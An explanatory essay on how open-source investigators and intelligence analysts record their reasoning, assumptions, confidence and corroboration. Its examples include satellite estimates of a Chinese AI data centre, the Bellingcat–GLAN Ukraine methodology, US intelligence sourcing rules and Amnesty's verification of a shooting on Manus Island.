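# Recording reasoning, confidence and corroboration in open-source findings

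## Open-source findings and the people who check them

An open-source finding is a conclusion drawn from material anyone can lawfully observe, request or buy, such as a video on social media, a building permit or a commercial satellite photograph. Human rights investigators use such findings to work out who shelled a hospital, and intelligence services combine them with what they learn in secret. Often nobody involved can visit the place or question the people in charge. The value of the finding then depends largely on the record of what the investigator saw, what they assumed, and how they reached the conclusion from there.

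### From turning fans to a working data centre

In August 2026 a satellite photographed a group of large new buildings near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres, and in the entry for this site, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, its analysts noted two things about Building 5. Its structure was complete, and some of the fans on its cooling towers showed coloured smears. Many satellite cameras record their colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade leaves a coloured trace and a still one does not. The fans, in other words, were turning. Epoch concluded that the building was operational, and its estimate for the whole site went from about 41,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity: the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.)

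The analyst observed only smears on some fans in one image from one date. Saying that the fans were turning already goes beyond that observation, though few people would dispute it. Concluding that the data centre is working requires assuming that operators run cooling towers mainly when there are servers to cool. That assumption is sensible but can fail, because engineers also run fans to test new equipment, and during a test an empty building could look much like a full one from above. An inference step is a move from an observation or an earlier conclusion to a new conclusion, together with the assumption that permits it. A judgement is the conclusion the analyst holds after completing the steps, such as "Building 5 is operational".

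American intelligence analysts use nearly the same vocabulary. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgements as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts must state an assumption openly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important information gap. They must also explain how the judgement would be affected if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their minds. For Building 5, such a note might read: "If this was only a test, the site's working capacity is still near 41,000. Motionless fans in several later images would suggest that it was a test."

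Epoch's analysts do part of this. In March 2026 they declined to call Building 4 fully operational because, although it already had cooling towers, they saw no condensed vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof. In May they changed their judgement, citing the fans and the cars parked out front. A reader can follow that reasoning, but the timeline does not state the assumption about why fans turn. The capacity figure also depends on how full the buildings are, which a picture of a fan cannot show. Epoch takes this from a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding district.

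People tend to confuse two aspects of how sure an analyst is. Likelihood is how probable it is that a claim is true. Confidence is how well founded the judgement is, given the quantity and quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. Suppose two analysts both think it very likely that Building 5 is operating, one based on a single image and the other based on two months of images and an electricity bill. One more photograph could easily change the first analyst's mind but would hardly affect the second's. Someone who hears only "very likely" can't tell how well founded the judgement is.

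More evidence does not always mean more confidence. Corroboration is support from a source whose errors do not depend on those of the sources already counted. The parked cars at Building 4 help a little, but they appear in the same image as the fans, and the same analyst may have looked at both. For Building 2, Epoch cites a local government announcement about a completion filing. The announcement is about construction, not computing, but its writers presumably never looked at Epoch's pictures, so any errors in it would not come from misreading them.

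### Who reads the record

Practitioners in four fields have developed ways to record reasoning, confidence and corroboration, mostly for subjects that have little to do with data centres. Those in each field were writing for a particular kind of reader.

The most formal guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a United Nations manual from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley. Its origins go back to 2009, when the Human Rights Center brought lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists to the Berkeley campus to discuss how digital methods could document abuses. After more than 150 expert consultations, the two institutions released an advance version in 2020 and the final version, in the six official UN languages, in 2022. The drafters saw it as a successor to earlier UN manuals that set standards for investigating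 suspicious deaths and torture.

The drafters count as open-source any information that a member of the public can observe, purchase or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. This includes satellite images that Epoch AI's analysts buy, both existing high-resolution images and new ones they pay for satellites to take, as described in its *Methodology*. Material that somebody else has hacked or leaked onto the public internet also technically counts, although law or ethics may rule out some uses of it. Writing to an internet user to ask for information falls outside the definition.

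The Protocol's intended users work for criminal tribunals, commissions of inquiry, fact-finding missions and non-governmental organisations. Remote methods appeal to them because they often arrive long after the events, or a state refuses to let them in. But a court will typically want proof that a video is authentic, along with its chain of custody, a record of who has held it since collection. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley concede that their documentation requirements may exceed what journalists and advocates are used to. They argue for meeting them anyway because nobody knows who will eventually read the findings. For example, a UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar used open-source material among its evidence and handed its information to a new investigative body with a judicial mandate. The Gambia then relied on the mission's reports when it brought a genocide case against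 Myanmar before the International Court of Justice.

Bellingcat began with a different audience. Eliot Higgins founded it in 2014 with just under £60,000 from a crowdfunding campaign. In Bellingcat's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), he recalls that he wanted to publish guides that taught people how to investigate and to give anyone doing so a place to publish. Its first major investigation traced the missile launcher that brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 to a Russian air defence brigade. Readers of a piece like that can often open the same video and map and try the steps themselves. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) similarly describes good practice as showing the working and the origin of the data so that anybody can replicate the method. For this audience, the article itself contains much of the record of the investigation.

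Amnesty International runs a digital investigations team, the Evidence Lab, and a Digital Verification Corps in which students at six partner universities authenticate images and videos from social media. Amnesty uses the findings to support its campaigns. The Lab's staff combine digital evidence with individual testimony. A public report cannot name a witness in danger, so some of the support for a claim may have to stay in Amnesty's files, and the public has to trust that it is there. Investigators also use one another's findings. According to Bellingcat, Amnesty's 2024 report on Gaza cited Bellingcat's work on damaged cultural and religious sites. That is proper, but anyone who counted the two organisations as separate sources for the same damage might be counting one investigation twice. This is called circular reporting, where several reports that seem independent go back to one origin.

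The fourth reader is an official who may never see the sources. ODNI's directive, which replaced a 2007 version, covers all intelligence analysis, both secret and open. Because a minister or a general often cannot examine an intercepted call, analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including the age of the information, the source's access and possible bias, and the chance of deception. ODNI also requires analysis to arrive in time for its customers to act on it, a pressure that war crimes courts do not face in the same way. Checking is internal, through reviews of finished reports and an ombuds who hears analysts' complaints. British analysts have their own standards, under the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment in the Cabinet Office.

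The records differ because their readers can respond to the findings in different ways. A defence lawyer can cross-examine the investigator about a missing file, and a judge can exclude the evidence. A newspaper reader can repeat a geolocation or stop reading. The official can do none of these things, and receives a description of the evidence instead of the evidence itself.

In *Law's capture of human rights focused open-source investigation*, Crawford-Holland, Smith and Williams object to treating the courtroom record as the best one for everybody. They argue that the new protocols defer too much to legal requirements and so shut out other ideas of justice and accountability. They are concerned with systemic and structural violence, but their point also applies to other subjects. A criminal court usually has to establish what happened on a given day and who was responsible. An estimate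 of computing capacity, by contrast, is a quantity that changes from month to month and has an error range, and a perfect chain of custody for the photograph would not make the occupancy rate correct.

### One organisation, two records

In 2018, Bellingcat researchers met lawyers from the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a non-profit that brings human rights cases, at a workshop on digital evidence from the war in Yemen. The lawyers reviewed the rules of evidence and worked with the researchers to try to turn them into simple steps. In 2019, the two groups tested a draft of the steps at a hackathon on alleged airstrikes in Yemen.

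A harder test came in 2021, when barristers in a fictional trial under the law of England and Wales argued over whether a real video of a Yemen airstrike should be admissible. GLAN had witnesses and experts face cross-examination, and Joanna Korner, now a judge at the International Criminal Court, presided. In the timeline on *The Justice & Accountability Unit*, GLAN and Bellingcat treat the result as showing the "notional admissibility" of such evidence. "Notional" is the right word, because this was a single mock hearing that the method's designers had helped to set up. They later revised the method to address problems the hearing had exposed.

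The partners launched the Justice and Accountability Unit in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and published its methodology that December after six outside lawyers had reviewed it. Bellingcat (2022) describes the methodology as a set of standard operating procedures. It is therefore more detailed than the Berkeley Protocol, which sets out principles and leaves each organisation to write its own procedures.

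To limit real or perceived bias, the Unit worked behind what its founders called a firewall. It had separate communications, and its investigators on Ukraine could not also write Bellingcat's public articles about the war. The Unit did not usually publish its findings, which it meant for prosecutors and other accountability bodies. This is nearly the opposite of Bellingcat's usual practice of publishing its work, which lets people check it. The Unit made an exception in 2025, when it published a report on cluster munitions in Kharkiv. The report drew on 32 separate investigations and concluded that a named Russian brigade had played a significant role in the attacks.

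The Unit closed in July 2025, and Bellingcat's annual report describes the closure as scheduled. GLAN's *Justice and Accountability Unit* names the successor as DRAGNET, a GLAN project that continues the work on open-source evidence. Before closing, the Unit had been updating its methodology and promised on its website to publish the new text "in the coming year". In early August 2026, GLAN and Bellingcat's *Methodology* page still offered only the December 2022 version. That version remains the Unit's public method, and it doesn't include anything the investigators learned in their last two and a half years.

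### A rival state as reader

None of the four wrote for a hostile government, and neither did Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* lists its audience as the public, researchers, policymakers and investors. But a hostile government could plausibly use such findings. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), presents satellite images as one of several possible ways to monitor future agreements on AI. Under such an agreement, one government might have to decide whether to accept another's estimate of what has been built in a field in Inner Mongolia or Texas.

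That government may well have a motive to reject the estimate, for instance because accepting it would mean admitting a breach. It may also know more than the people who made the estimate. If the data centre is on its own soil, it can ask the owner how many chips are inside. If the data centre is abroad, it may have secret sources. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a public attempt at a national total, expresses the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of its own. A government with a better secret estimate can seldom publish it without revealing how it got the figure. So when it dismisses an outside estimate, onlookers cannot easily tell whether it knows the number is wrong or merely dislikes it.

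The courtroom record in war crimes trials is the nearest model for this problem, because a defendant has every reason to reject the evidence and often knows exactly what happened. But in a trial, a judge decides the case against a standard of proof, the level of support a court requires before it states a conclusion. Rival states often have no judge whose ruling both will accept, so the state that disputes the evidence also decides whether to believe it.

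It can also interfere with the evidence. Someone who knows that analysts look for coloured smears on cooling fans can run the fans in an empty building, or try to have them off when a satellite passes. Every step an analyst discloses helps dishonest checkers as well as honest ones, and this drawback of openness is greater for this audience than for a newspaper's readers.

In return, open sources let a rival check the evidence without trusting ODNI's internal reviews or Bellingcat's reputation. It can buy the same image, or use its own satellites, and count the fans itself. To check the whole estimate, it would need an audit file containing the sources, assumptions, calculations, reviews and revisions behind it. With the Horinger file, a government that thought 81,000 was too high could dispute the 76% occupancy rate and give its own figure. It could still reject the total without giving a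 reason, but other governments would then see that it could have identified the faulty step and had not.

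## Recording the steps from source to conclusion

The fullest public instructions for keeping an audit file are in Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network's *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine*, the manual that the Justice and Accountability Unit used for its Ukraine work. The manual covers what investigators must write down and save while they geolocate a video, that is, work out where someone filmed it. It does not teach geolocation itself, because its intended readers already know how to do it.

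One of the manual's sample database entries, CIV0463, is a good example to follow because its finding is modest. An investigator has images of what appears to be the cargo section of a 9M55K, a Soviet-designed artillery rocket that releases bomblets in flight. The section, which held the bomblets, is stuck in a road in a residential area of Kharkiv. A Red Cross site is metres away, and Google Maps lists a school across the road. The investigator could tell the general direction the rocket came from but not the launch site. The manual contains only this short entry, not the rest of the file, so the steps described here are those the rules would have required of whoever opened it.

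### Opening the file

The investigator first creates a shared folder labelled with the incident number. It holds a document for the incident assessment (the final report), research notes with the investigator's name in the title, a spreadsheet of links, and folders for saved web pages and for images and videos. The investigator works on an encrypted laptop behind a VPN, a service that hides the computer's real internet address from the websites it visits. Investigators browse social media through research accounts and record each account's details in a register. Anyone who wants to use a different VPN provider must ask the lead investigator, who records the decision and the reason in a memo. These records matter because everyone who joins the Unit accepts that they may have to testify, and a defence lawyer could ask years later which account they used to find a particular video.

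The research notes contain a search log, where investigators record their search terms, including small variations, and the search engines they used. They also explain why they ran any search that isn't obvious. For the Kharkiv rocket, the obvious searches would combine the street name with words for "rocket" in English, Russian and Ukrainian, on Google and on the Russian engine Yandex. A search for nearby army barracks would need an explanation, such as "looking for a military target that could explain the strike". Without it, a later reader could not tell whether the investigator was deliberately looking for contrary evidence or just browsing.

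Meanwhile, a browser plug-in called Hunchly saves every page the investigator opens in that window. Investigators may not edit these captures themselves, so one who has accidentally exposed something personal consults the lead researcher, who can record the edit. The captures are complete, so they cover what a tired investigator forgets to log. The log is still needed because the captures include a great deal of irrelevant material and don't record the investigator's reasons.

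Anything that might be evidence also goes onto a sheet that Mnemonic, a separate archiving organisation, uses to preserve copies. For each photograph or video, the investigator looks for the earliest copy online and cites the person who posted it, even if the investigator first saw it on a large Telegram channel that had copied it. The captures should show the steps between the copy the investigator first saw and the earliest one. When a later copy is longer or sharper, the investigator preserves that as well.

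Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network do not require investigators to preserve satellite images, because they do not consider these at risk of removal, though downloading a copy can help if a subscription will run out. That exception may be adequate for a crater in Kharkiv, but it would weaken a file about a data centre, where the satellite image is often the main evidence and a rival government might want to examine it years later. An image provider can change its archive or its licence, or stop selling images of a region.

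### Content an analyst can test

Investigators sort everything they find into two categories. Examinable content is material an analyst can test, such as a video, a satellite image, a flight log or a single tweet. Descriptive content, such as a newspaper article or a witness statement published by an NGO, only reports that something happened. The category depends less on the material's form than on what the analyst can do with it. A photograph of a death certificate is mostly writing, but it is examinable because the analyst can compare its details with other material.

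The drafters insist that descriptive content is not necessarily less reliable. A careful NGO with staff in Kharkiv may know far more than anyone looking at Telegram from abroad. They separate this content from verified findings because readers need to know that an investigator who repeats the NGO's account has not verified it. For example, the Unit reported a confirmed number of civilian deaths only when it had evidence it could examine, such as images of death certificates or tombstones that investigators could match with other footage. It listed ranges from news organisations and NGOs separately, without comment on whether they were true. The confirmed number would often be lower, and investigators had to make clear that it was only what they could confirm online.

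An examinable source can still be wrong. Google Maps entries are examinable, but an analyst can often establish from one only that somebody labelled a building as a school. The sample entry carefully describes the location as "registered on Google Maps as a school", which leaves open whether children were still going there.

The database has a similar safeguard for dates. One field holds the claimed date of the incident, or the date when the first images appeared. Another holds the assessed date, which investigators fill in only if they have evidence beyond descriptive claims. If the second field is empty, readers know that nobody has checked the date in the first.

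The same sorting would help with the Horinger estimate. Epoch AI's image of the cooling fans is examinable, since anyone with the picture can look for the smears. The reported rack occupancy of 76% is descriptive until someone finds a way to test it. The site total combines the two, so a reader cannot tell from it which part an analyst has tested.

### Keeping what does not fit

The incident assessment opens with two to four key findings, followed by a summary of the descriptive content, an account of the searches, the analysis of the examinable content, any statements by the Ukrainian and Russian governments, and a short conclusion. Investigators must not fill gaps in the timeline with guesses. If they cannot explain an event, they must still record it and say why they cannot explain it.

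Suppose no footage from the Kharkiv street shows any bomblets. There is an innocent explanation, because the cargo section of such a rocket flies on after releasing them and lands elsewhere. But an opponent who noticed the gap and found no mention of it would reasonably wonder what else the investigator had left out.

Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network apply the same thinking to rival explanations. Investigators begin without a settled hypothesis and search for a military justification for every Russian attack. As a rough guide, they look for military installations within 200 metres of the impact. If a prominent incident turns out to be staged, they keep it in the database with a warning to show that they investigated it.

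Their legal briefing explains why the Unit could not throw away the awkward parts. A defendant can usually ask to see background material that might undermine the prosecution's case or help the defence. The briefing gives the example of a conversation in which two investigators agree to ignore information that points away from a suspect. Earlier drafts of a report can also count as such material, and Google Docs keeps them automatically. Investigators therefore have a practical reason to address contrary evidence in the report itself.

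Even so, another person could not repeat the investigation exactly. Search engines and social media sites choose results partly based on what they know about the user, so the same search from a different account might well return different pages. One of the Unit's investigators, using a new research account, at first saw mainstream material such as BBC reports, and had to search for about a week before the site began to show him the obscure local posts he needed. The Unit kept the cookies on its research accounts, partly because deleting them often led platforms to delete the accounts. It routed its VPN through the United States because some sites withhold results from European users.

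The manual calls for investigations to be "replicable and traceable". "Traceable" is more accurate, because a second person can use the saved pages to see what the first one saw and follow their steps, but cannot run the search again under the same conditions. This matters more for a claim that the investigator looked for a military target and found none than for the video, which the second person can examine for themselves.

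### The same inference, badly and well

A careless summary of the Kharkiv entry might read:

> Russian forces hit a clinic in Kharkiv with a cluster rocket.

That sentence contains claims about the weapon, the place, the attacker and the target, and a reader cannot tell which of them the investigator established. A better version records each step separately. Any details below that are not in the sample entry are invented.

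1. **Observation.** In Video 1, a metal cylinder is sticking out of a damaged road surface.
2. **Weapon.** The cylinder's size and fittings match reference photographs of a 9M55K cargo section. This assumes that whoever published the photographs labelled them correctly.
3. **Place.** The buildings behind it match satellite images of Novhorods'ka Street. This assumes that nobody moved the cylinder before filming. The broken asphalt around its base supports that assumption.
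4. **Surroundings.** A Red Cross site is a few metres away. The investigator found nothing to show whether it was treating patients that day.
5. **Attacker: not established.** Both armies have had rockets of this type. The angle of the cylinder suggests a direction but not a launch site.
6. **Target: not established.** The cargo section keeps flying after it releases the bomblets, so it may land well away from whatever the crew aimed at.

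The longer version is duller and claims less, but it shows which steps an objection affects. If a witness says that soldiers dragged the cylinder into the street for a photograph, that casts doubt on step 3 but not step 2. With the one-sentence version, the same testimony would cast doubt on the whole finding. The objection is plausible, since the Unit's legal briefing mentions movable objects such as bomb remnants as a reason a court might doubt a video.

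The Unit's template would not quite produce this list. Investigators using it describe how they verified each item, with links to the other items, in enough detail for somebody to retrace the work. But the template has no line for assumptions, so "nobody moved the cylinder" would appear only if the investigator thought to mention it. The style guide also recommends the passive voice for neutrality, as in "Reverse image search was performed". Readers of the report then have to check the research notes or the database to find out who did the search.

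### A plan written before the search

The manual is one way of carrying out the Berkeley Protocol, and its drafters believe it complies with the Protocol's principles. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley chose not to tie the Protocol to particular software so that it would remain useful as technology changed.

Under the Protocol, investigators write more of the record before they start searching. Its chapter on preparation covers a digital threat assessment, a digital landscape assessment (roughly, who uses which platforms in the place under investigation) and an online investigation plan. The annexes include a template for each and a form for collecting online data. A plan is useful to a checker because it records what the investigators intended to look for before they knew what they would find. The checker could compare it with the search log to see which questions they dropped.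 The Unit instead had a standard table of factual questions that investigators could adapt to each incident.

The stages after preparation are online inquiries, a preliminary assessment of the results, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Verification has three parts: analysis of the source, of the file's technical properties and of the content. For the Kharkiv video, the investigator checks who posted it and whether they could have been there, whether the file shows signs of alteration, and whether the footage shows the street named in the caption. Investigative analysis is a separate stage because the video could pass all three checks and still leave open who fired the rocket. The final chapter, on reporting, covers written, oral and visual presentation.

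The Unit departed from the Protocol in one respect to keep a better record. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley recommend using several search engines and browsers to make results more diverse. The Unit used several search engines but only one browser, Chrome, because Hunchly would not have captured searches made in other browsers, or investigators would have had several sets of captures to cross-reference. The Unit judged that changing browsers would affect the results too little to justify these problems. That seems sensible, although it is hard to test from outside because search companies do not publish how their rankings work.

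### Endnotes for officials

American intelligence rules address a point that the Unit's template leaves out. ODNI's analytic standards require analysts to distinguish the information they have from their assumptions and judgements. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers the evidence. ODNI issued both in January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*.

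Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgement, alternative view or confidence level depends on one. The endnote gives the source's producer, title and date, and a reference precise enough for a reader with access to retrieve it. Analysts should cite the most original source in a usable form. They must also explain why a source matters if this would not be clear to a reader who opened it.

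Each source also needs a descriptor, a short note on anything that affects its quality or credibility. For the Horinger fans, a descriptor might read: "Single commercial satellite image, August 2026. The resolution is high enough to show colour smears on some fans. The image cannot show whether the building contains working servers." The last sentence is the most useful because it can keep an official from inferring too much from a clear picture.

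ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement about the sources as a whole, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the key judgements, and which support or contradict each other. The statement is optional, but ODNI considers it more important as the number and complexity of sources grow.

None of this records the search path. Analysts must avoid exhaustive lists of sources, and they may not add background references merely to show how widely they looked. This helps busy ministers, but readers can't tell from the endnotes whether anyone searched for evidence against the judgement.

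The rules also let an agency send out an assessment in a crisis without its full sourcing and reissue it with the endnotes within 30 days. If a source may change or disappear, such as a web page or a phone call with another analyst, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. For an estimate that applies to a stated period, the agency keeps the source material for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. A large data centre can take years to fill, so by the time a government disputes an early estimate, the web page behind it might be gone from both the internet and the agency's files.

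Outsiders face a more basic obstacle, because the directive requires an agency to remove the sourcing information from an assessment before publishing it, with no exception for sources that were already public. An official with a security clearance can therefore look up the newspaper article behind a judgement, but a member of the public or a rival government would not learn which article it was.

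### Purchased data and machine output

In December 2024, ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a set of more specific rules for open sources. Federal News Network reported that it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. The new text is unclassified, so companies and universities can use it for training.

Pangea Research, a site that explains intelligence tradecraft, quotes the standard's definitions. Publicly available information is anything published, broadcast, open to a casual observer or otherwise accessible to the public. Commercially available information is data that companies usually sell, lease or license to the public or to non-government customers. An analyst produces open-source intelligence by using only these two kinds of information to answer an intelligence question. In Pangea Research's example, a news article is public information, a satellite image is commercial information, and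 an assessment of troop movements based on both is intelligence.

The public and commercial categories overlap more than that example suggests, because the definition of public information also includes things available "by subscription or purchase". A satellite image on general sale seems to fit both. Still, Pangea Research sensibly concludes from the distinction that a citation should show when a reader would have to pay to check it.

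The rule on resold data is more useful for estimating computing capacity. If the company that supplied the data did not create it, the analyst must name whoever did, say where the data is hosted and describe any changes the supplier made. For example, an analyst might find an occupancy rate for a Chinese data centre on a market research platform that took it from a local newspaper, which took it from the developer's press release. Citing only the platform would make the developer's claim look like market research, and the same claim could easily be counted twice.

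The standard also tells agencies to limit how much "unevaluated" open-source data they share, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. This is presumably because a rumour seems more credible when it comes from another agency.

The 2024 version is the first to require citations for artificial intelligence. Pangea Research describes this as treating an AI tool like any other source, whose reliability the reader must be able to judge. For a generative model, that means recording the version, the prompt and any system-level instructions, since changing one of them can change the answer. For a vision model that finds objects in satellite images, it means recording the model's training data, its accuracy and the confidence threshold the analyst set.

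A checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a self-published guide, includes two measures of accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the objects a model marks that are really there, and recall is the share of the real objects that it marks. Suppose a model marks 100 cooling units on the roofs of a data centre, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 70%. About 90 of the marks are real units, but these are only 70% of the total, so the true number is nearer 129 (90 divided by 0.7). An analyst who wrote "100 cooling units" without the two percentages would have undercounted the units by more than a fifth, and readers of the report could not correct the figure.

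Use of generative AI is harder to record well. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's blog post for the software vendor Babel Street, gives an example descriptor that appears to come from the standard itself. The descriptor names a fictional chatbot platform and quotes the prompt, which asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. The prompt shows what the analyst asked for, but not whether the cited articles exist or support the text, and language models can invent references. The analyst still has to open the articles and, under the older rule about preferring original sources, cite them instead of the chatbot's report.

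Saving the prompt is not enough in any case, because the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day. Under ICS 206-01, analysts must keep a record for at least a year of any fast-changing source that helped to shape their conclusions. On a natural reading that includes a chatbot's answer. It would also help to record what the answer was for. If an analyst asks a model for Russian slang words for a rocket and then uses them as search terms, the evidence is whatever the searches find, and a line in the search log should be enough:

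> On 14 March, I asked [model, version] for Russian slang for rocket debris and saved the answer. I searched for four of the six terms on Yandex and opened the results myself.

If an analyst relies on a model's summary of twenty Russian posts, the summary becomes part of the argument, so a checker will want the posts, the saved summary and some sign that a person compared them. The summary should not count as an additional source.

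The Unit's 2022 manual has no rule about generative AI. If investigators had used a chatbot in the recorded browser window, Hunchly would probably have captured the answer, since it saved every page they visited there. The model version and the reason for the question would have been recorded only if the investigators had put them in their notes.

### What a checker could find

The table compares the Unit's manual with the US rules. The Berkeley Protocol has no column because the Unit's manual is one way of applying it.

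| Question | The Unit's manual | US intelligence rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a record of the search? | Yes: terms, engines, reasons for unusual searches, and saved pages | Not in the finished assessment |
| Are the inferences written out? | Yes, for the verification of each item; the conclusion is short | Endnotes connect judgements to their sources |
| Are assumptions labelled? | The template has no place for them | Yes, if the argument depends on them or they fill an important gap |
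| Do rejected explanations stay on file? | Yes, along with staged incidents and unexplained facts | Alternative views in the text need sources; the sourcing directive has no rule for those dropped earlier |
| Can an outsider see the record? | Prosecutors and courts can; the public usually cannot | Readers with access can; agencies remove the sourcing before publication |

Amnesty International, which has witnesses to protect, is harder to compare because its reports do not show whether staff logged their failed searches or kept the explanations they rejected. Amnesty could often share a search log for public videos without naming anyone, if it first removed details that might lead back to a witness.

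A hostile checker would need both columns of the table. The Unit's file would show where investigators had looked, while an American assessment would be more likely to show what the analysts had assumed. An estimate of computing capacity needs both, and the assumptions probably matter more, because analysts have to infer so much from a satellite image of a roof.

### What the mock hearing tested, and the price of the method

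The strongest public test of the Unit's records is still the 2021 mock hearing over the Yemen airstrike video. The founders designed the hearing with OSR4Rights, a project at Swansea University. Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network explain the English rules of evidence it followed in their legal briefing. A judge first asks whether the evidence is relevant, and a genuine video of the attack plainly is. Relevant evidence is normally admissible, but the judge can exclude it if using it would make the trial unfair.

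The search records mainly help show whether the investigation was fair. If the defence says the investigators wanted to blame one side, the log and saved pages show whether they also looked for other explanations. The records cannot prove the video is real, which is a matter for an expert witness. At the International Criminal Court, the threshold for admitting evidence is lower and judges concentrate on how much weight to give it, so a good record is more likely to affect how far they believe the video than whether they admit it.

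Nobody argued the same case again with an ordinary journalist's notes, however, so the hearing could not show how much the extra records contributed.

That leaves open whether the effort is worthwhile for others. The Unit's manual lists ten investigators, supported by lawyers, and assumes dedicated devices, highly secure digital infrastructure and a budget that lets people work "quite slowly". Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network warn that their approach may not suit organisations that need to process a lot of data quickly. They suggest that large coalitions and groups relying on volunteers consider a lighter process. They also say that courts will not automatically reject evidence because its collectors lacked such a manual.

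The expensive parts of record-keeping are the equipment, the secure storage and the staff time needed to get several investigators to work in the same way. Other parts take a few minutes each, such as explaining an odd search, separating a claimed date from an assessed one, or noting a fact that does not fit. An organisation that tracks many data centres cannot document each one as thoroughly as a war crimes case, but it could write down once why it treats turning fans as a sign of working servers, and refer to that note in every entry where the assumption matters.

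## Deciding whether sources corroborate each other

An investigator has to decide how many of the sources for a claim count as separate evidence. Circular reporting can make one Telegram post look like ten sources, and OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley list it among the hazards of online material. They describe external corroboration as information from outside an item that matches its content and so supports it. Copies of a false story also fit that description, so the investigator has to ask as well whether the second source would probably have looked different if the first had been wrong.

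### Finding where an item began

OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley add a caution to the Justice and Accountability Unit's rule about finding the earliest copy. They prefer the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online", because someone may have removed an earlier copy or shared the item by email or in a private messaging group before anyone posted it publicly. A search can therefore reveal a common origin but can seldom rule one out. For example, two Kharkiv residents who post the same photograph an hour apart may be strangers who both received it from the same neighbour.

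Shared mistakes suggest copying. Reporters working separately will often agree on the facts, but they are unlikely to misspell a street name in the same way, or to both write 1,240 servers where the original announcement had 1,420. An investigator who finds such a match should treat the later report as a copy unless there is evidence otherwise.

The investigator then looks at who posted the item. An account's other posts may show whether its owner is in the country they claim to be writing from. Precise claims are easier to prove or disprove than vague ones, and investigators tend to trust a text from the time of the events more than one written long afterwards. Precision also affects how strongly two witnesses corroborate each other. If both mention "explosions", they may be describing different nights. If both describe three blasts from the north just after ten past two, the match is unlikely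 to be a coincidence, and the investigator has to determine whether they are independent witnesses or one is repeating the other.

### Same instrument, same model, same interest

Sources that reach their conclusions independently can still make the same error if they rely on the same evidence. If two analysts study one satellite photograph separately, comparing their readings can reveal mistakes in how either interpreted the image. But if the seller misdated the photograph, both analysts will get the date wrong.

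Sources can also share a model, meaning the assumptions that turn an observation into a conclusion. Suppose one analyst counts the cooling units on a data centre's roof, another counts the diesel generators outside, and both make the same guess about which chips are inside. Their counts are separate evidence about electrical power, but any conclusions about the chips rest on the same guess. The same problem could arise with the Kharkiv rocket if two investigators photographed different pieces of debris but identified both from the same mislabelled reference picture.

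Two people who have never met may have the same reason to exaggerate, and that shared interest is harder to detect from the material itself. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley tell investigators to look at a source's affiliations, ideology, funding and any ties to the parties in the conflict. By the same logic, agreement between enemies is very valuable evidence, and so is an admission that damages the person who makes it.

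Two sources may pass these tests on one point and fail them on another. Two videos from different phones can be independent evidence of where a rocket landed, while both captions take the date from the same news alert. So the investigator has to repeat the tests for each inference step.

A source with an obvious interest can still be useful. Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network tell investigators to verify content separately from judging the person who posted it, since a biased or untrustworthy account can post material that others can check. A soldiers' propaganda channel may write a false caption, but the apartment blocks in the background of its video are harder to falsify. The channel also chooses which videos to post, so ten genuine clips can together give a false impression that no single clip gives. The Unit's investigators therefore search in several languages with both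 neutral and partisan terms, which reduces the chance that one side's material is ranked too low to be found.

### The shooting on Manus Island

Amnesty International had to apply these tests in 2017, when it investigated a shooting while working from thousands of miles away. On 14 April, people heard shots at a detention centre on Manus Island in Papua New Guinea, where the Australian government was holding more than 800 refugees and asylum seekers. The media reported that some shots had gone into the centre, but the local police commissioner, David Yapu, said soldiers had fired several shots in the air.

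In First Draft's *How verification can change a government's narrative*, Sam Dubberley, who managed Amnesty's Digital Verification Corps, describes how the team examined 21 images and six videos that seemed to come from the centre that day. They first looked for earlier copies with two reverse image search tools, because each searches a different collection of pictures, and used still frames to search for the videos. They found nothing from before 15 April.

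Next the team needed to establish the location, which was difficult because journalists had rarely got inside the centre. Australian Greens MPs had posted photographs of it on Flickr in 2013. News reports placed the shooting in "Fox Compound". None of the maps the team had found used exactly that name, but a 2014 map from the broadcaster ABC marked a "Foxtrot Compound". Satellite imagery from 2014 showed four buildings there with green roofs and a fence to the south and west. The team compared a picture from the night of the shooting with the satellite image and an older press photograph. The roof shape matched both, the window grilles matched the press photograph, and the fence matched the satellite image.

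The 27 files from the refugees aren't 27 independent sources. They came from people in the same camp who had good reason to want the outside world's attention, and Dubberley doesn't say how many people took them. The reference material is much more varied. Politicians, a press photographer and a satellite had recorded the buildings years before the shooting, so nobody could have produced those pictures to fit the refugees' account. Together they are strong evidence for the location.

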